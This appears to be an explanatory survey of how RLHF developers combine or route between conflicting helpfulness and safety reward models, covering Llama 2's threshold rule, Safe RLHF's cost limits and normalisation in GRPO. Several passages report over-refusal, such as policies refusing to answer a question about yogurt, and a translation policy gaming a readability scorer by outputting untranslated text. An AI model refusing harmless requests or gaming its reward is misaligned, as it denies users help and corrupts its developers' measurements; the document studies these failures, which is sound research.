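# Routing between domain-specific reward models when their preferences conflict

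## Reward models, routers and two kinds of disagreement

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train a second language model, the policy, which is the one people eventually talk to. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback because the scores are based on comparisons in which people marked the responses they preferred. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

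Many developers now train a policy against several reward models at once. Each scores a different quality, such as helpfulness or safety, or a different domain, such as mathematics or conversation. Two reward models will sometimes rank the same two responses in opposite orders, so developers need a way to choose between the scores or combine them. They can use a hand-written rule, a fixed weighted sum, or a router, which is a component that selects or weights the reward models for each input. Some routers learn to do this from data, and a learned router may apply a trade-off between safety and helpfulness that nobody has stated or checked.

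### From preference pairs to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The raw material for the middle step is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. To get from comparisons to scores, developers need a formula that links the two, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a score r, it reads:

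P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

The reward model starts as an ordinary language model. The developer adds a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, then trains the whole model on the preference pairs. For a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Lambert notes that most developers go through the data only once because reward models overfit easily.

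Only differences between scores enter the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A safety score of 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself. Annotators often record how much better one response is, but the common practice is to reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected", which loses most of the information about strength of preference. Meta included the size of the preference in the loss for its Llama 2 model but removed it for Llama 3, when the gains had shrunk. The lack of a fixed scale and the lost information both matter when someone tries to add a helpfulness score to a safety score.

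### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of π₀, the model before this stage. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the objective by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy.

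That loop is expensive and often unstable, and in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They began from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solved for the score, this becomes

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

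The Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another, so the extra term cancels. What is left is a loss that contains the policy and no separate reward model:

L = −E[log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])]

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the reinforcement learning methods of the time on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

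Objectives can still conflict when there is no reward model. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) write one DPO loss for each objective, each with its own preference labels. When two losses push the policy's parameters in opposite directions, there may be no step that improves both, and if the losses are added with weights, the weights determine which objective gets worse. Chen and colleagues correct the direction of each step to protect the objective that is doing worst. They found that the correction could overshoot towards an objective the user cared little about, so they cap each objective's share of the correction at its weight, which the user still has to set.

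### Why developers keep several reward models

Part of the reason is practical, since different tasks offer different evidence. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and Lambert describes two kinds of model that rely on this: outcome reward models, which estimate whether the final answer is correct, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Neither is much use for judging the tone of a condolence letter. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, released with a large open-weight model in November 2026, describes as current practice a mixture of automatic checks, rubrics (lists of criteria) that a judge model applies, and generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. The company also names conflicts it has to manage, between safety and instruction-following and between helpfulness and accuracy. Its own results give an idea of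 the balance it struck. Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

An alternative to routing is to train one reward model on all the data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) tests this with HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic that has a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. The paper trains 54 reward models from two families of small language models, some on helpfulness alone, some on harmlessness alone, and some on both. In one example, the harmlessness model treats an email request as a breach of privacy and scores a refusal higher. The helpfulness model scores the informative answer higher, and so does the mixed model, but by a smaller margin.

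The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, they got right only 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These are poor results, since random guessing on two-way comparisons would get half of them right. On one adversarial instruction-following test, the harmlessness-only models picked the better response 74% of the time, the helpfulness-only models 23%, and the mixed models 21%. On a standard test of helpful answers, the figures were 16%, 96% and 94%. On both tests, the mixed models scored within two percentage points of the helpfulness-only models, although nobody had set a weight favoring helpfulness.

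Tanwar and Atanasova also found that nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were among the most active for harmlessness. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons from the helpfulness model into the mixed one, its scores shifted in one direction, and copying from the harmlessness model shifted them in the other. They tested only small models, and larger ones may have enough capacity to represent the two separately. Still, the results are a decent argument for separate reward models, because conflicts that are hidden in a single score are at least visible when there are two.

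### Error and values

Two reward models can disagree for different reasons. Suppose a patient who takes blood thinners asks an assistant about a painkiller. One reward model scores an answer highly because the drug it names looks harmless, while another scores it low because the drug raises the risk of bleeding. Whether the drug is safe for this patient is a pharmacological question with a correct answer, so at least one of the models is wrong. This is disagreement from error, and a better judge can settle it.

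The two models can also disagree when both are correct about the pharmacology. A full answer lets the patient treat the pain tonight, but the patient might misread it and bleed. An answer that only says "ask your doctor" removes most of that risk and most of the help. The helpfulness model scores the full answer higher, the safety model scores the referral higher, and each score is accurate for what it measures. This is a disagreement of values, and more accurate reward models would only make it more pronounced.

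Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, make nearly the same distinction for disagreement among the human annotators from whom reward models learn. They call disagreement "noise" when it comes from slips, fatigue or unclear instructions, and recommend finding and fixing the mistake. They call it "signal" when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, because then no single correct label exists. They also warn against forcing agreement. In a project they cite, UCLA researchers defined violence on television so strictly that their annotators agreed very well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as an action crime series.

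*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence on how common each kind of disagreement is in real preference data. It examines two datasets in which several people judged every pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The paper sorts samples of these cases by cause, allowing more than one cause per case. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% of sampled cases in the first dataset and 24% in the second. Differences of taste over length played a part in 38% and 44%. Annotators also regularly disagreed about whether and how to refuse a request, mostly in the first dataset.

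Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models gave one response about as clear a lead on contested pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed. Even where most annotators had called a tie, a model trained on majority labels gave its favoured response a 66% chance of being preferred, against 79% for pairs with real agreement. Taking the majority label is a sensible way to remove random errors, but when annotators disagree because their values differ, it keeps only the larger group's preference and discards the evidence of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models that predict a spread of scores instead of one number, and these were noticeably better at identifying contested pairs.

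Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no preference at all. People asked to rate something they have no view on will usually give a rating anyway, and may give a different one next time. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. These annotators may each answer consistently, so repeating the question will not reveal that they disagree partly because they interpret it differently. A persistent conflict between two reward models may therefore reflect bad measurement rather than a conflict of values.

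Reward models also add errors of their own, because they learn from a finite sample of language and then score any text they are given. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods that express this uncertainty by attaching an upper and a lower bound to each score. These bounds can roughly indicate whether a conflict between two reward models comes from a lack of data. If one model's bounds for two responses overlap widely, its ranking of them is uncertain, and more data may resolve the conflict. If both models have narrow bounds and still rank the responses in opposite orders, lack of data is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, because a model can give narrow bounds around a wrong score.

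### How often reward models disagree

Lee, Cho and Park (October 2026) measured the disagreement directly in *Which Preferences to Train On?* They took responses from a language model not yet optimised for any of the objectives, scored them with two reward models, and counted how often both ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Two unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time.

| Data | Objectives | Same order |
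|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Harmless and helpful | 26.0% |
| BeaverTails (dialogue) | Harmless and helpful | 26.1% |
| BeaverTails (dialogue) | Humorous and helpful | 35.6% |
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Humorous and helpful | 38.3% |
| Reddit posts (summaries) | Good summary and faithful | 43.6% |
| Reddit posts (summaries), other summary scorer | Good summary and faithful | 43.8% |

The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models order about three pairs in four in opposite ways. They agree far less often than chance would predict, so a response that scores well on one will probably score badly on the other. The summarisation scores are close to unrelated, which is much easier to handle because a policy can often raise one without lowering the other. Lee and colleagues found that with the second summary scorer, even policies trained separately for different weightings ended up nearly the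 same. A router's division of the weight hardly matters when objectives barely conflict.

The 26% reflects flaws in the scorers as well as conflicting values. The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers were both built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the harmlessness scorer is known to reward refusals of harmless questions. Policies trained mostly on its scores refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and it rewarded the refusal. A different harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised it. Tanwar and Atanasova's results point to the same defect. On a test of over-caution, their harmlessness-only models picked the right response for 99% of the prompts that should be refused but only 6% of those that should be answered. Reward models like these have learned to treat refusing as safe, which is a mistake even when judged on harmlessness alone.

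Error probably does not explain all of the disagreement, though. The prompts in BeaverTails are harmful, so refusing is often correct, and Lee and colleagues did not see the yogurt problem there, yet agreement was still only 26%. It is unknown how much of the disagreement in either dataset comes from error and how much from values, and a router cannot determine this from the two scores alone.

### Three answers to one patient

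Three responses to the patient on blood thinners can be used to compare ways of resolving a conflict. Response A, the direct one, names a painkiller and a dose. Response B, the qualified one, explains which painkillers raise the risk of bleeding, names a usual alternative and lists what to check with a pharmacist first. Response C only refers the patient to a doctor. The scores below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The weight on safety is w, and the weight on helpfulness is 1 − w.

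| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum at w = 0.3 | Sum at w = 0.5 | Sum at w = 0.7 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| B, qualified | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.5 |
| C, referral only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.2 |

None of the three answers beats another on both scores. Together they form a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A fourth answer with helpfulness 0.5 and safety 0.4 would lie off the front, because B is better on both. Accuracy is enough to rule out that fourth answer but not to choose among A, B and C.

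A weighted sum never chooses B. It chooses A when w is below 0.5 and C when w is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, A and C tie at 0.55, while B scores 0.525. On a graph of helpfulness against safety, B lies just inside the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can only pick points on or outside such a line. Lee and colleagues call the part of the front that a weighted sum can reach "supported".

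This depends on the scores. B's two scores add up to 1.05, and it would win at some weight if they added up to more than 1.1. Weighted sums can produce intermediate answers, as Lee and colleagues show. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their policy gave a plain list with all the weight on helpfulness, a refusal with all of it on harmlessness, and the list with a reminder about local laws and licences at equal weights.

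Passing over B, as the weighted sum does, makes sense if a developer looks only at average scores. A policy that gave A to half of all such patients and C to the other half would average 0.55 on both scores, which is better than B on safety and equal on helpfulness. But each patient gets only one answer, and under that policy half of them would get a risky answer and the other half would get almost no help. Whether to judge a policy by its average or by each answer is itself a question of values.

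In a combined reward model, each scoring component is an expert. A gate is a router that gives every expert a weight, with the weights summing to one. It can set different weights for different prompts, such as a safety weight of 0.7 for the painkiller question and 0.1 for a question about holiday plans. In some systems, it learns the weights from data. But a gate still can't select B from the three responses to the painkiller question, because no value of w does. Hard routing uses one reward model for an input and ignores the others, which amounts to setting w to 0 or 1, so the patient gets A or C.

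Other rules do select B. One is to take the response whose lower score is highest, which is 0.5 for B against 0.2 for A and C. A written limit on harm, as in Meta's Llama 2, can also select B if the limit is set at the right level.

The worse-score rule also has a weakness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preference pairs determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 0.4 to all three safety scores therefore changes neither the safety model's predicted preferences nor the weighted sum's ranking. But the worse scores become 0.6 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.2 for C, so the rule now picks A. Weighted sums are sensitive to scale, so if the safety scores were doubled, the switch from A to C would come at w = 1/3 instead of 0.5. To use either rule sensibly, someone has to decide how much safety counts as equal to how much helpfulness, and the two sets of preference pairs don't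 determine this.

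## Llama 2 and Safe RLHF: a written limit on harm

A limit on harm seems to remove the need for an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. The developer decides how much harm is acceptable and trains the policy to be as helpful as it can within that limit. Two projects did this in 2023. Meta wrote a cut-off score into the training of Llama 2, a family of language models released that July. In October, a group at Peking University proposed Safe RLHF, which sets a ceiling on average harm and adjusts the weight on safety until the policy stays below it. Both sets of models are long out of date, but papers from 2026 still extend Safe RLHF's method and reuse its harm scores.

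### Llama 2's rule

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, a single model would have to learn which response is better and also learn to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, and the tension between helping and refusing might confuse it. During reinforcement learning, each response got one score:

- the safety score, if the prompt had a safety tag or the safety score was below 0.15
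- the helpfulness score in every other case

This is hard routing by a written rule. The tag applies to the whole prompt, while the threshold applies to each response, so different models can score two responses to the same untagged prompt.

Meta rescaled the result before training on it. It first applied the logit function, ln[s/(1 − s)], then whitened the scores, which usually means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Meta said it did this to increase stability and properly balance the score against the penalty for drifting from the original model. Rescaling keeps the responses in the same order, but the logit widens the gaps between scores near 0 or 1 relative to those near the middle. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 then counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

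On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses but also mark down more harmless ones, so choosing 0.15 favors few false alarms. The test set is full of attempts to provoke bad answers. Ordinary prompts produce far fewer unsafe responses, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the responses that fall below the threshold in ordinary use.

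### The tag and the patient

For the patient on blood thinners, the result depends on whether someone has tagged the prompt. Response A, which names a painkiller and a dose, has an invented safety score of 0.2, just above the threshold. Without a tag, all three responses get their helpfulness scores, and A wins with 0.9. Tagging the prompt switches all three to their safety scores, and C, the bare referral, wins with 0.9. B, the qualified answer, does not win in either case.

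On the untagged prompt, any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.9 would lower A's score to 0.2, and B would win. But the rule only swaps one score for another and forbids nothing, so a dangerous answer can still win. For example, on an untagged prompt, a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.14 beats a harmless but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.10.

It is hard to say whether this prompt would be tagged. *Llama 2* describes tagged prompts only as those that "might elicit potentially unsafe responses". Meta's instructions for writers of adversarial prompts list medical advice among the risky topics, which suggests that this prompt would be tagged. But under Meta's guidelines, a good answer to such a prompt deals with any immediate danger, explains the risks, then gives further information if possible. B does this better than C. A safety model that had learned the guidelines well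 might therefore give B the highest score, so tagging the prompt would favour B. The invented scores are for a safety model that gives a referral the highest score. Whether a real one would do so depends on how annotators applied the guidelines.

Meta's accuracy figures suggest that wrongly tagging an ordinary prompt as risky lowers accuracy by about 16 points, while failing to tag a risky one lowers it by about four. For pairs in the safety test set where annotators found one response significantly better, the safety model preferred that response 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, perhaps because Meta had trained the helpfulness model on some safety data too. For such pairs in the helpfulness test set, the figures were 64.6% for the safety model and 80.7% for the helpfulness model. However, accuracy counts every error equally, and one dangerous answer may matter more than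 several unhelpful ones.

Meta also tested for over-caution by training models with increasing amounts of safety data, up to about 100,000 examples alongside some 900,000 for helpfulness. Average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores held steady. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test set. Wrong refusals were much more common on a set of 210 borderline prompts that look dangerous but are not, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The painkiller question is more like these than like an average prompt, so the steady average is weak evidence that the patient would get a helpful answer.

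### Safe RLHF: a cost with a fixed zero

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) starts by changing how responses are annotated. Annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe, and it counts as safe only if it poses no risk of any of 14 listed kinds of harm. They then rank the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, detailed instructions rank above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

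The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, its loss is

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, y₂))

Here s is +1 for a response labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below zero.

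Those extra terms set the boundary between safe and unsafe, which preference pairs alone cannot do. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the harmlessness rankings alone, it ordered 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, and no cut-off on its scores separated safe from unsafe. The first cost model trained with the labels ordered 74.5% of pairs correctly and matched 95.6% of the labels.

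The labels set the zero of the cost scale, but other values are harder to interpret. Under the loss above, σ(C) is the model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would call the response unsafe. A cost of 3 corresponds to about 95%, and a cost of −3 to about 5%. The rankings add some information about severity, so a high cost can mean that the response is very harmful or only that annotators would almost certainly label it unsafe.

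### The multiplier

Dai and colleagues first write down a strict goal: maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible response, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

The developer chooses d. To enforce the limit, they use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on harm. The policy trains to maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), and after each step the multiplier changes according to

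ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (E[C] + d)

where α sets the speed. While the average cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises. Once the average falls below the limit, λ falls too, and helpfulness regains influence. With λ at 0.5, α at 0.04 and an average cost five points over the limit, one step raises λ by about 10%.

In the update, Dai and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, so safety has a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which corresponds to w in the earlier example. Safety gets half the weight when λ is 1 and three quarters when λ is 3. Safe RLHF therefore still uses a weighted sum at every step, but the developer sets the limit on harm and training finds the weight. All prompts share that weight, whereas Meta's later Mixture of Judges sets separate limits for each task.

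### Three rounds of training

The experiments began with Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful and harmless answers in roughly equal numbers. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new responses and annotations, retrained the reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to elicit harmful answers from the latest policy and added the prompts that succeeded.

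| Round | Limit on average cost | Multiplier at start | Cost model: pairs in right order | Cost model: safety labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final policy. The project's own annotators labelled the responses, so these figures reflect the project's definition of harm. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The final policy gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness by human judgement, and 245 and 268 by GPT-4's. A 238-point lead corresponds to winning about four in five comparisons. The annotation cost around $70,000 and the training equipment about $120,000.

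Dai and colleagues also trained policies with the weight on cost fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. This is a little surprising because, in theory, each weight has one best policy, so training with the right fixed weight should lead to the policy that Safe RLHF approaches. Seven values may have been too few to include a good one, or the policy may learn better while the weight moves. In either case, with the multiplier, a developer doesn't have to search for the weight by hand.

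### Average harm and harm in each response

Replacing the strict limit with an average one changes what the patient gets. If every response must have a safety score of at least 0.4, A is ruled out and B is the best choice because it is more helpful than C. If safety only has to average 0.4, a policy can give A five times in seven and C twice in seven. Its average safety is exactly 0.4 and its average helpfulness is 0.7, compared with 0.55 for always giving B. The average limit therefore favours a policy that gives most patients the risky answer and offsets that risk by giving the others almost no help.

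*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy passes even though the second response is unsafe. Given how the cost model works, the −10 mostly reflects near-certainty that the first response is harmless, and it is odd to let that offset harm to someone else.

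They fix this by penalising max(C, 0), the amount by which each response exceeds the limit. Safe responses contribute zero, however low their cost, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. The multiplier in this method never falls during training, and the researchers cap it to stop it growing too large.

They compared the two approaches using the Safe RLHF project's first reward and cost models. The policy trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −12.50, well below the limit of zero, but 9.4% of its responses still exceeded the limit. With the penalty on each response, 3.9% did. On a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding shares were 23.3% and 8.5%. The cost model that judged these responses had also trained the policies, which could make both methods look safer than they are. GPT-4, judging answers to a mostly different set of prompts, rated 51% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses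 safe on the Alpaca model, compared with 72% with the new penalty. According to the reward model, helpfulness did not decline on either model.

Whether a policy meets a limit on average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy's responses have an average cost of 4 on risky prompts and −8 on ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is −2, which meets a limit of zero. With four risky prompts for every ordinary one, the average is 1.6, and the same policy breaks the limit. Dai and colleagues adjusted their mix of prompts at the start of each round, so meeting the limit of −3 may have required different behaviour in the third round than in the second.

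*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constraint between a limit on the average cost and a limit on every response. It sorts the costs of the policy's responses from lowest to highest, does the same for a reference policy, and compares the two lists position by position. Ideally, the new policy would have the lower cost at every position. The condition used in training is looser. It adds up the improvements and ignores positions where the new policy is worse, so it encourages lower costs throughout the list but doesn't guarantee them. Developers can give the most harmful responses more weight. The researchers report more harmless responses than with Safe RLHF, including on a test set unlike the training data, and competitive helpfulness.

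In the painkiller example, if safety must average 0.4 among the worst tenth of responses, the most helpful policy almost always gives B and gives A to about one patient in thirty. The developer now has to choose both the limit and the share of responses it covers, and the second choice affects patients as much as the first.

Other methods leave the choice of limit until after training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one policy over a range of risk levels, so that an operator can adjust the level when using it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces its answer. This suits organizations that want different limits, such as a hospital and a games company, but the limit in use may differ from the one in the developer's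 paper.

### Getting the policy to meet the limit

The painkiller example also shows why the multiplier may not settle. Under the average limit of 0.4, A and C tie when λ is 1. Just below 1, the best policy gives everyone A, which exceeds the limit and pushes λ up. Just above 1, the best policy gives everyone C, which is well within the limit, so λ comes down again. The penalty for moving away from the original model makes these switches less abrupt, but the policy and the multiplier can still oscillate.

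Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the usual guarantees cover only the average of all the policies that training passes through, but developers release the last one. In a toy problem with two possible responses, the limit allows the unsafe one at most 30% of the time, and standard training swings around the solution without ever settling.

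Their correction updates the multiplier using a prediction of the next signal from the limit. If g is the current signal and g′ the previous one, the prediction is 2g − g′. When a violation shrinks from 4 to 3, the multiplier is updated as if the violation were already 2, so it starts easing off before it overshoots. Li and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the last policy approaches the best one at a steady rate if training can adjust the probability of every response directly. For a neural network, they prove that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update. Both proofs assume that some policy meets the limits by some margin.

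They then tested the method on Alpaca-7B, again with the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models. The corrected version met the safety limit and scored better than standard training on both reward and safety. But the researchers had deliberately chosen step sizes that make standard training unstable. Their multiplier step was 0.5, while Dai and colleagues had used 0.01 and 0.04. The test shows that the correction works even with these step sizes, but it doesn't show that the original Safe RLHF training had failed to settle.

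Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a different way for a limit to lose its force. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common training algorithm in which the policy writes several responses to one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the developer first adds the reward and the penalties together and then normalises the total, a penalty's real weight becomes

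λ × (standard deviation of the penalty) / (standard deviation of the total)

A penalty that varies little within the group therefore has little influence, whatever its multiplier. Raising one multiplier also changes the divisor, which changes the influence of every other term. Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and each penalty separately before adding them. This no longer preserves the original objective exactly, as they acknowledge, but raising a multiplier now reliably strengthens enforcement.

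They also write their limits as rates, such as "no more than 1% of outcomes may break this rule", which is much easier to understand than an average cost of −3. In a driving test with a vision-language model, they required the car to stay on the drivable area 99% of the time. It did so in 92.8% of the real scenes with separate normalisation and 88.7% without, so neither version met the limit. A reward that dropped to zero whenever the car broke any main rule did worse, at 80.0%, because it gave the model too little to learn from. Strict limits can be hard to train on for this reason.

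One test used school mathematics problems, with short answers as the goal and correctness as one of the limits. A seven-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of the problems right with separate normalisation and 73.1% without. An older constrained method with an extra learned component reached 89.1%. None of these experiments sets helpfulness against harm, so they test whether the mechanism enforces a limit but not how well it would handle a conflict between values.

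### Who decides what counts as harm

A written limit is easier to question and change than a learned router. Readers can find 0.15 or −3 in the published papers, argue that it is too strict or too lax, and train a new policy with a different value. But the same number can permit different behaviour depending on what people labelled as harmful.

Meta left out of Llama 2's safety data every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. *Llama 2* explains that Meta believed people would prefer safer responses. Some of the excluded choices, which the safety model never learned from, were probably mistakes, but others may have come from annotators who thought a useful answer was worth the risk.

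Safe RLHF's list of 14 harms includes animal abuse and "controversial topics, politics", but not medical advice. The closest entry is misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. An accurate answer that names a risky painkiller might therefore get a safe label and a cost below zero, although Meta lists medical advice as a danger in itself. The patient could get A under one project's limit and C under the other's, even if both teams had the same tolerance for harm.

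Dai and colleagues kept 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, and each of the 70 had matched at least 90% of the researchers' own answers in a test. The researchers also checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. These checks catch carelessness, but they also screen out people who consistently disagree with the researchers about what is harmful.

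Later work still relies on those labels. Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both trained against the project's first cost model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) uses a later version to test a new method for enforcing limits. The user can set the safety threshold, but the costs still come from judgements that 70 annotators made in 2023.

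## Adding several rewards in one training run: log-sigmoid sums, GDPO and GD2PO

Safe RLHF adjusts the weight on safety during training, but many developers just add the scores of several reward models and train the policy on the total. Although every reward in the sum has a weight of 1, a reward whose scores vary more between responses has more influence on which response gets the highest total, as with the penalties that Girgis and colleagues studied.

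### The reward with the larger spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculate the size of this effect in *MO-GRPO*. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the correlation between the first reward and their sum is σ₁/√(σ₁² + σ₂²). With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the sum has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second, so training on the sum is almost the same as training on the second reward alone.

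They saw this happen in translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B on the sum, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy had partly stopped translating. One output was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. In a similar test with Chinese, training raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 14.7% to 68.7%. When they scaled both rewards to the same spread before adding them, the share was 5.6%.

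The readability scorer also caused part of the problem by wrongly giving untranslated text high scores. With a penalty for output in the wrong language, only 1.2% of outputs were in the wrong language, even with the plain sum. The rewards disagreed because of the scorer's error, and its scores dominated the sum because they had the larger spread.

The spread of a Bradley–Terry model's scores depends partly on how consistently the annotators agreed, because near-unanimous labels push the scores further apart. Developers do not usually choose this spread, so a safety model trained on clear-cut cases could outweigh a helpfulness model trained on matters of taste by accident.

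### Log-sigmoid sums

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before adding. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is

P(good) = σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref is the reference response's score. They want the trained policy to favour responses in proportion to π₀(y|x) · P(good)^(1/β), which is the original model's probability adjusted for how likely the response is to be good. As in the derivation of DPO, training on a score u with a penalty of strength β leads to a policy proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u/β), so the two match if

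u = log P(good) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

With several reward models, the goal is a response that is good on every measure. Wang and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one measure is independent of the judgements on the others. The probability of being good on all of them is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

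u = Σ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x))

Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant that preference data leave undetermined in each prompt's scores. Adding 0.4 to every safety score changed the winner under the worse-score rule, but it has no effect here because the reference score also rises by 0.4.

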